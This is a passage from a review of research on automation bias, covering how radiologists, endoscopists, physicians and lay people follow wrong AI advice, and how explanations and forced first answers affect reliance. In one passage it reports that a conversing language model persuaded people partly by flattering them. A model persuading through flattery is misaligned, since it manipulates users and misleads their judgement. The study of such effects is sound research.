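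| Radiologists | Accuracy after a correct suggestion | Accuracy after a wrong suggestion | Estimated accuracy on the last 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have been right on 70% of the last 40 mammograms. By this estimate, only the very experienced group did better, and only slightly. In the joint error formula, the inexperienced radiologists had an m of about 80%, but they also had an f of about 20%, meaning they rejected about one correct suggestion in five. These rejections may reflect ordinary disagreement about categories more than distrust of the AI.

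Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the radiologists may have scored 80% partly because the correct ones helped them. The drop to 20% may therefore include the loss of that help as well as the harm done by wrong suggestions. Unlike Taib and colleagues, the researchers had no unaided readings of the same images, so they could not measure the harm separately.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists three more limits. The AI was simulated, its error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but doesn't establish how large the effect is in routine screening. It could be larger or smaller. A system that errs once in several hundred cases might mislead radiologists more reliably when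 it does err, because they have less reason to be suspicious of it. But radiologists may look harder when they are responsible for a real patient.

The radiologists might also have followed a wrong suggestion from a colleague. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it came from an AI system or a human expert. If this holds for mammograms, part of what researchers call automation bias is a general tendency to follow advice when the answer is uncertain. A second human reader who sees the first reader's opinion would then be open to the same error, which is one reason to have them read independently.

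### How much experience protects

Experience helped most when the suggested category was too high. On the researchers' measure of how strongly such suggestions swayed readers, the inexperienced group averaged 4.0, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* found a similar pattern among nine readers when software falsely marked aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the marks, but only 7 with them. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both conditions.

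Experience seems to protect less against the software's misses than against its false alarms. The readers in Taib's experiment had worked for a median of 14 years and handled the false alarms well, but they still overlooked many of the cancers that the software had missed. An expert can inspect a false mark and reject it, but when there is no mark, the expert has to search the whole image as carefully as before. Skitka's lesson about automation errors likewise reduced commission errors but not omissions.

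Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents at Ankara University written descriptions of 15 fictional breast-imaging cases, without images. The researchers had generated the cases with ChatGPT and then checked them. Each description came with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a sentence interpreting it, and residents were randomly assigned versions in which the estimate was right or badly wrong. They then chose a BI-RADS category and a next step, such as a biopsy or a return to annual screening.

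Wrong AI risk estimates had little effect on residents in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging. They made the right management decision in 90.7% of cases with a correct estimate and 89.3% with a wrong one. Among residents in their first three years, the figure fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. When the AI underestimated the risk in a case that was cancer, it fell from 92% to 48%.

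The residents' median confidence in the wrong estimates was 2 on a five-point scale, compared with 4 for the correct ones. Like the students in Skitka's simulator, the less experienced residents followed advice they had some doubts about.

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues also argue that residents could categorize a case correctly and still follow the AI's error when deciding how to manage it. When the AI's estimate was wrong but residents chose the right category, their management decision followed the AI's error in 19.4% of cases. The reverse, a wrong category with the right management, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. If the argument is correct, an auditor who checked only the categories would miss some of the harm to patients.

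However, the paper's own totals do not support this comparison. In the 150 evaluations with a wrong estimate, residents chose the right category 93 times and the right management 101 times, so evaluations with only the management right must have outnumbered those with only the category right by eight. If 19.4% of the 93, or 18 evaluations, had only the category right, then 26 had only the management right, which is 17% of the 150 and not 4.3%. The 4.3% may come from a narrower count. The fall in correct management among early-stage residents doesn't depend on that figure and is the firmer result, although it comes from ten people reading text.

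### The Swedish screening trial

These experiments can't show whether women are better off when their radiologists use AI. The strongest evidence on that comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial in southwest Sweden. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI-supported group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for mammograms that scored 8 or more, marks on suspicious areas.

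*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) reported on the cancers that screening detected. The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which took longer to measure because doctors diagnose these cancers after a normal screening result and before the next round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published those results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

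| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group detected 29% more cancers, with the same rate of false alarms and 44% less reading. This is much better than the laboratory results would suggest. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, cites two non-randomised studies in which detection also rose, by 17% and 18%.

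The result for interval cancers is more modest. Gommers and colleagues aimed to show that the interval cancer rate with AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse than with standard reading. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the standard group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met that goal. But the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases", reports a 12% reduction. This is the difference between 93 women and 82, which could easily be chance. The AI group also had fewer large, invasive and aggressive interval cancers, but the researchers present these comparisons as descriptive only.

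It is also unclear how much the extra detections helped. AI-supported reading found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, or one fewer for every seven extra detections. Most of the other six were presumably cancers that would have been found at a later screening or would never have caused trouble. Detecting cancers that would never have caused trouble is overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment that does no good. It also raises the measured sensitivity, which is roughly the number of cancers detected at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the European panel takes as a sign of real benefit. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because a small invasive cancer can also grow too slowly to matter. As Sánchez notes, MASAI measured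 neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

### Why screening can improve although readers can be misled

The MASAI trial compared two ways of organising the work, while the laboratory experiments focused on cases the software got wrong. Readers in the trial could find more cancers overall with the software's help, even if its wrong scores made them miss some.

A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that 1,000 women have breast cancer and that two radiologists without AI find 740 of the cancers, about the same share as in MASAI's control group. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers detected at screening and 45.0% of interval cancers. At those rates, it would give its top score to about 645 of the 740 cancers that the radiologists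 find and 117 of the 260 that they miss. It would give lower scores to the other 95 that they find. If AI made the radiologists overlook 45% of those 95, which is the proportional drop in Taib's experiment, they would miss 43 cancers that they would have found without it. They would still find more cancers overall if the top scores helped them find more than 43 of the 117.

Taib's test set made the software look far more dangerous than it would in this example. The software missed 35% of the cancers in the set, all chosen by the researchers, and its errors on women without cancer were just as over-represented. This was a sensible way to study errors with only 60 cases, but it is little help in estimating how often they occur.

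The radiologists in MASAI also had plenty of practice disagreeing with the software. Sending every mammogram to a single reader would have halved the work. The work fell by 44%, which suggests that about one mammogram in ten had a top score and went to two readers. Yet in an interim analysis that Sánchez reports, radiologists recalled only 2.2% of the women in the AI group, so they must have decided that nothing was wrong in most of the top-scoring mammograms. By contrast, the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment began with ten suggestions that were all correct.

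The trial also moved the second reader to the mammograms where most of the cancers were. This makes a low score riskier in one respect, because it removes the second reader and may make the remaining one less careful. Cancers missed this way would tend to appear as interval cancers, and the trial found no sign of an increase in those. However, not all interval cancers are due to readers' mistakes. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains that some are fast-growing and were not there at the time of screening, and others were invisible on the mammogram.

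MASAI therefore shows that the combined system did well but leaves m unknown. To estimate m, a screening programme could have other radiologists re-read a sample of low-scoring mammograms without the software, especially those of women who later developed cancer.

Many Swedish regions have started to use AI in screening. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told Lund University that this is in principle merely a matter of integrating the software into existing IT systems. But the trial tested only one version of the software, with one rule for assigning readers and one group of radiologists. The newer version of Transpara gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but to 44.5% of interval cancers, almost the same as before. So it got better at recognising the cancers that radiologists already find, but not the ones they miss. Radiologists who noticed the improvement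 might reasonably trust the software more, and so check less for the cancers on which it had not improved.

### Performance after the software is switched off

If Bainbridge's worry about lost skill applies to doctors, they should get worse at working without the software after using it for a while. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

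Software that highlights possible adenomas on the live video helps while it is running. Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Repici and colleagues, with 685 patients, in which it raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another, by Wang and colleagues, the rate rose from 20.3% to 29.1%.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported that endoscopists at four Polish centres found adenomas in a smaller share of patients during colonoscopies done without AI after the centres began using it. According to Sánchez, the study covered 19 experienced endoscopists and compared the three months before AI was introduced with the three months after. The endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage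 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The drop also remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

However, the study was observational. Budzyń and colleagues looked back at records and did not randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without the software, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Sánchez mentions general trends over time, the season and the mix of patients. For example, if the later patients had fewer adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even if the endoscopists were just as skilled as before.

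Even if the software did cause the drop, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to highlight something and searched less carefully when it was off. A reminder or regular sessions without the software might correct that habit, while lost skill would need retraining. Researchers could begin to tell the two apart by recording where endoscopists look and by testing them on still images of adenomas, where they don't have to search.

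Either change would matter even with the software running, because endoscopists still have to find what it misses. But patients could still be better off with the software if it is always on, because the gains in the randomised trials could outweigh a loss of this size.

Nobody appears to have replicated the finding yet. Sánchez searched four medical databases up to 20 August 2026 and found no other study that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after a period of using AI. Sánchez selected the studies alone and did not aim to be exhaustive, so the search may have missed one. The search found no such measurement for radiologists, and the MASAI trial did not test how well its radiologists read mammograms without the software afterwards.

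## Physicians and the public advised by language models

A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that answers questions and writes text or code on request. Its advice is harder to check than the instructions in Skitka's simulator, which students could compare with the gauges. A language model usually gives reasons for its answer, but these can be just as fluent when the answer is wrong. A doctor who asks ChatGPT about a puzzling patient has no such gauge and may not learn the true diagnosis for weeks, if ever. People also choose whether to ask, and they probably ask most often about the questions they find hardest, where they are least able to spot an error.

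Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) come close to a direct test in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Some participants talked with a language model that argued for an answer, while others saw only a line stating the model's answer. The conversations were much more persuasive. However, a model in conversation can also reply to objections and flatter the other person, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. The extra persuasion may therefore have had little to do with the quality of the model's arguments.

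### Trained doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial, led from Lahore University of Management Sciences in the summer of 2025, that tested whether doctors with training in AI would catch a language model's mistakes. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half the doctors, chosen at random, got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*,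 describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant.

According to the plan in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Each plausible diagnosis earned one point, and each of the other parts earned one point if it was partly right and two if it was completely right. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

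| Result | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

If these averages cover all six cases, as the plan implies, and the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, then the effect on the three altered cases was about twice as large. The second group's accuracy on the altered cases would be about 62%, compared with 90.5% for doctors with sound advice. This suggests that the doctors didn't copy every error, but that many errors still got into their answers. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the average includes doctors who didn't look at the advice.

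Every group in the trial had ChatGPT, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. The same is true of the drop in accuracy in Dratsch's mammography experiment.

The trial also did not include untrained doctors. It shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent the errors, but untrained doctors might have done worse, as Skitka's students did without her lesson on automation errors. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions work suggesting that language models may help doctors more if the doctors have had AI-literacy training, but using good advice and catching bad advice are different skills. To measure whether training helps doctors catch bad advice, researchers would have to randomise the training and then plant errors. Teachers are already trying such courses without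 that evidence. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combined a lecture on AI's limitations with a chatbot exercise.

### A warning light based on three models

The Lahore group then tested a remedy applied at the moment of decision. In the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, meant to give them realistic expectations, and a percentage and a traffic light for each recommendation.

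According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the researchers used the average to set the light. It was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. Only two of the three raters were independent of the adviser, because GPT-5.1 was rating its own model's advice.

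Physicians with the two cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. This gain can't be subtracted from the 14-point loss in the first trial, because the second trial used a different model, different doctors and different scoring. Syfrah (2026), a website that copies trial registrations, lists up to 18 points for the leading diagnosis and no more than one for any other item. It is also unclear whether the accuracy figure, the light or both made the difference.

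The light can be wrong, and its design makes some mistakes likely. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80% and the three models rate a recommendation at 95%, 90% and 60%. The average is just under 82%, so the light is orange, even though one model's rating is far below 80%.

Planted errors are also probably easier for such a light to catch than real ones. If GPT-5.1 would normally give the right diagnosis, it has a good chance of detecting an altered one. In routine use, the light would have to catch GPT-5.1's own errors, which the model may well give with high confidence. The other two models may make some of the same errors, since developers train language models on much of the same text.

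A warning light that misses too many errors can be worse than none. Suppose ChatGPT is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and doctors without a light let through half of these errors, or 25. With the light, they become suspicious of answers marked red and less careful with the rest, so they let through 10% of the errors marked red and 90% of the others. If the light turns red for 40 of the 50 errors, 13 get through. If it turns red for only 20, 29 get through. On these invented figures, the light has to catch more than half of the errors to reduce the number that get through.

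False alarms would also be more common in practice than in the trial. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. In the trial, where half the advice was wrong, nearly nine in ten red lights would mark wrong advice. If only 5% of the advice were wrong, about three in ten would. Doctors who noticed this would have good reason to start ignoring red lights, and those who didn't would reject a lot of sound advice.

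### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied how the general public uses language models in three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 answers. They adapted seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

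Participants with access to AI could open a chat with GPT-4o next to each question. Hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. The researchers randomised which answer it gave for each question, so the same person got both right and wrong advice. The first experiment also had a group with no AI. In the third, participants answered one question without AI as a comparison. Some participants in that experiment earned money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they had been right.

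| Correct answers | Without AI | AI set to be right | AI set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The best-known result is that people accepted "incorrect AI answers 80% of the time", as reported, for example, in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. The exact figure is 79.8%, from the first experiment, and it covers only questions on which the AI was set to be wrong and the participant had opened the chat. Participants opened the chat on only 52.8% of the questions with a wrong AI, so they followed wrong advice on about 42% of all such questions. Across all three experiments, they followed wrong advice on 73.2% of the questions on which they had opened the chat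 and the AI was wrong.

Even the 42% overstates the damage, because most participants without AI also got these questions wrong, and the AI's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of anyway. Access to a wrong AI reduced accuracy by 14 percentage points, which suggests that roughly a third of the wrong answers people took from the AI replaced right ones and the rest replaced mistakes they would have made without it.

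Shaw and Nave call the behaviour cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem while still thinking about the rest. But the experiments measured whether people followed wrong answers, not how closely they scrutinised them, so someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing counts as having surrendered. Two other findings do fit the idea. Participants with access to AI were more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the AI's answers were wrong, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong advice.

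In the second experiment, participants with 30 seconds per question answered fewer questions correctly, with or without the AI, than those with unlimited time. But after opening the chat, they followed wrong advice about as often (72% compared with 75%). In the pooled data, people under time pressure replaced the AI's wrong answer with the right one in only 6% of cases, about 12 percentage points less than usual. They were apparently still willing to reject the advice but less able to work out the answer.

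Financial incentives and feedback had a larger effect, raising the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%. People also followed right advice slightly more often, so they were judging the advice better rather than distrusting all of it more. Yet these participants answered 64% of questions correctly without AI and 46% with wrong advice, a bigger drop than in the group with no incentives. They had become better at the questions, so they had more correct answers to lose. The experiment always combined incentives with feedback, so it can't show which helped.

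### Questions the model could not answer

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The main measure was whether people would rather give no answer, which Shaw and Nave did not record. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Few people remember such details, and text on the internet rarely mentions them. The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that almost always got these questions wrong.

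In the second experiment, 44% of the answers from people without AI were some form of "I don't know", compared with 3% from people who could ask the model. When the advice appeared automatically in a later experiment, the figures were 35% and 1%. Across all the experiments, people without AI or incentives answered 27.5% of questions correctly, and those with AI 9.2%. So besides encouraging guessing, the AI must have led some people to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people without incentives averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

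In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for saying "I don't know". Under that rule, it pays to answer only if you are more likely than not to be right. The incentives made people ask the model somewhat less often and get more answers right, but people with AI still said "I don't know" only 2% to 8% of the time. In the first of these experiments, people with AI would have lost about 38 cents on average over the six questions under this rule, and people without it about 8 cents.

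### Whether deference is reasonable

Shaw and Nave accept that relying on a source that is usually right can be sensible, and write that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational. Marcoccia and colleagues tried to rule out this defence by using a model that was nearly always wrong. They argue that following that model can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool.

That argument doesn't work, because whether following advice is sensible depends on what a person knows at the time. The participants never saw the model's name. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried the questions on stronger models, including GPT-5.5. These models failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others, so someone used to them would have had good reason to expect a right answer. The film experiments show how much harm misplaced reliance can do, but they can't show that it was unreasonable. The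 researchers say that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually correct.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of a person who takes AI advice. Let h be the person's accuracy alone and a the AI's accuracy. Let r be the share of right advice that the person accepts when their own answer was wrong, and w the share of wrong advice they accept when their own answer was right. Subtracting h from the formula leaves the gain from having the advice:

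(1 − h)·a·r − h·(1 − a)·w

A doctor who is right in 80% of cases and accepts all of the model's advice gains 10 percentage points in accuracy if the model is right in 90% of cases, but loses 30 if it is right in half, as in the altered arm of the Lahore trial. The formula assumes that the doctor and the model err independently, which is optimistic. But it shows that a person who can't tell good advice from bad should still accept most of it if the AI is clearly more accurate than they are. *Beyond AI advice* finds that accepting freely can even work better than bringing in a second person to settle disagreements.

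Of the experiments described here, Shaw and Nave's are the best suited to testing whether deferring to AI improved accuracy, because they measured accuracy with right advice, wrong advice and no advice. In the first experiment, participants averaged 46% without AI and would have averaged about 51% with an AI that was right half the time. If they behaved the same way whatever the AI's accuracy, any assistant that was right more than about 36% of the time would have helped them. This supports the objection more than one would expect from the 80% figure. For people with incentives and feedback, the threshold was about 53%, so an assistant that was right half the time did not help them. They could also see that it was often wrong, and they still followed 58% of its wrong answers after opening the chat. That is harder to call reasonable, although they may have opened the chat mainly when they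 were stuck.

To test whether people adjust their reliance on an AI to its quality, Jones and colleagues varied a model's accuracy. Participants discussed a series of science, logic and probability questions with a model that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable model ended up persuading them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong model persuaded people 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%. People started out trusting the model and stopped only when they saw it fail. That is reasonable when feedback is quick, but when it isn't, people will go on trusting a bad model as much as a good one.

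Neither Lahore trial can show whether the doctors were right to defer. Both lacked a group without AI, and half of the altered advice was wrong, far more than a doctor would expect from a model worth consulting. None of these experiments applied Moray's test of weighing the time a check takes against the harm it prevents. Hardly any checking is worthwhile for a question about a film with a few cents at stake, but a great deal may be when a patient could be harmed.

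Doctors can also defer too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Access to the model did not significantly improve their scores, but the model alone scored higher than both groups, and 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. On these cases, the physicians with GPT-4 would have done better on average by copying its answers. In a clinic, though, a doctor first has to gather the facts that a written case supplies, and a model can use only what the doctor has noticed and typed in.

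## Explanations, forced first answers and the performance of human–AI pairs

The physicians in Goh's trial scored lower than the model they could consult, but the scores alone don't show whether they rejected its right answers, accepted its wrong ones or never asked it. Researchers can find out by recording each person's answer before and after showing them the advice.

In this invented example, two insurance reviewers each decide whether to pay or refuse the same 100 claims. Working alone, each gets 70 right. They then see the software's recommendations, 80 of which are right, and can change their answers. The last two columns count the claims on which each reviewer's final answer matches the software's.

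| First answer | Recommendation | Claims | Reviewer A agrees | Reviewer B agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 15 | 21 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | | 100 | 84 | 84 |

Over-reliance is the share of the 14 claims in the third row on which the reviewer gave up a right answer for a wrong one, 50% for A and 7% for B. Under-reliance is the share of the 24 claims in the second row on which the reviewer kept a wrong answer, 38% for A and 13% for B. Appropriate reliance is the share of all 38 disagreements that the reviewer settled correctly, 58% for A and 89% for B. A finishes with 78 right answers, fewer than the software alone, and B finishes with 90.

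Yet both reviewers agreed with the software on 84 claims. Overall agreement adds together the claims they would have agreed on anyway, the changes that corrected an error and the changes that introduced one, so it doesn't measure any of the three kinds of reliance.

Many experiments don't ask people for a first answer and count every wrong recommendation they accept, which here would be 13 of 20 for A and 7 of 20 for B. That count includes the six mistakes A and B had each already made alone, but it still allows a fair comparison between randomly assigned groups because such mistakes should be about equally common in each group.

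### Tests of explanations

Designers hoped that explanations would help people tell good advice from bad. If software shows which words or figures led to its answer, a person can reject the answer when the reasons make no sense. Early tests seemed to support this, because people who saw explanations scored higher than people working alone.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in this evidence in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. In the tests they reviewed, the AI was much better at the task than the people were. In one, people identified deceptive reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87%. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people accept more of its advice will raise their scores, even if they are no better at judging that advice.

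Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighting on the most influential words or, for the logic questions, a short argument prepared by one of the researchers.

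On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, which was also better than the AI alone. With highlighting for the recommended answer, they scored 88%. No type of explanation significantly improved scores over showing just the recommendation and confidence in any of the three tasks. Explanations generally made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

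The book reviews were a partial exception, since highlighting improved accuracy on them by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone got those reviews right, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, thought that many explanations had failed because checking them took too much effort. Like Moray, they assumed that people check when the benefit justifies the effort. Someone who needs as long to check an explanation as to do the task has little reason to use it. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Most participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, helped by a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually about 80%. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted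 on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The highlighted route made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which take a lot of work to solve, it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. A written route ("left, up, right") was harder to follow and worked no better than no explanation. When the researchers coloured the part of the route beyond the wall blue, the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong suggestions. A bonus of 50 cents per correct maze, instead of 1 cent, also reduced over-reliance.

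The mazes show that explanations can work, but they are a favourable case because a person can quickly see when a route crosses a wall. Highlighted words in a beer review don't show whether the review is positive overall, so a person still has to read it. That may be why Bansal's explanations persuaded people but weren't much use for checking the AI's answers.

An explanation can both help and harm the same people. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 200 participants classified prices. The transparency added by explanations was directly associated with fewer changes from a right answer to a wrong one. But it also led participants to see the AI as more competent and more responsible for the decision, which was associated with more such changes. The experiment found no comparable effect on changes from wrong to right. The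 researchers randomised the explanations but not the participants' trust or sense of responsibility, so the evidence for two separate routes is weaker than if they had randomised those too.

Another possible remedy is to show people arguments for two answers, so that they have to choose between them. Bansal and colleagues found that this did no better than explaining one answer. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried it with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, on questions where the model's confidence was low. When people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17 percentage points on questions the model got right and by 5 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

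Xu and colleagues interpret this difference as over-reliance. The evidence for that is weak, because people did no worse on the model's errors than they had alone. Showing both answers was meant to help people catch those errors, but it didn't clearly do so.

### Answering before seeing the advice

If people don't make the effort to check the advice, a designer can require some effort before they accept it. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where examples include checklists and diagnostic time-outs. They are meant to interrupt a quick judgement at the moment of decision.

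Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying an AI's advice, using 199 online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. One group had no AI. Two groups saw an AI's suggestion and explanation at once, and one of these also saw the AI's confidence when it was low. Of the remaining three groups, one had to click a button to see the suggestion and explanation, one had to wait 30 seconds, and one had to give an answer first, which they could then change.

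The forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions on questions where they would have done better without the AI. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, which they found harder to use and trusted less.

The gains were larger for people who scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how motivated someone is to make a mental effort. If an employer introduced forced first answers, the reviewers least inclined to check might therefore benefit least.

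Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that forcing also made people accept less of the AI's correct advice. In the joint error formula, forcing lowered m but raised f, so it could increase total errors where the software is usually right.

The standard experiment makes everyone give an answer before seeing the recommendation. If answering first reduces over-reliance, the experiment will underestimate how often people follow bad advice at work, where the recommendation may be on the screen from the start.

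People who have committed to an answer may also be reluctant to give it up. Gor, Sung and colleagues studied this in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), using a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players. Teams of up to three agreed on an answer, saw two AI systems' answers, explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. Together, the teams and the AI did better than either did alone.

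Under-reliance was the more common mistake. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct AI answer, and the AI misled them in 1.7%. When one of the AI systems repeated a team's wrong first answer, under-reliance rose to 64.5%. The systems' confidence scores didn't help much, because they were little better than chance at showing who was right when people and AI disagreed. Explanations that cited particular clues in the question were more useful and helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often.

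Every team had to answer first, so the tournament can't show whether committing to an answer caused the under-reliance. The organisers also designed the questions so that players and AI systems could make up for each other's weaknesses, which gave the pairs a better chance than they would have on many ordinary tasks.

A forced first answer also removes much of the time saving that may have been the reason for buying the software, because the reviewer has to do the whole job before seeing its output.

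### Pairs compared with the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The researchers extracted 370 effect sizes and expressed them as Hedges' g, which puts results measured in different units on the same scale:

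g = (pairs' mean score − comparison mean score) / standard deviation × [1 − 3/(4N − 9)]

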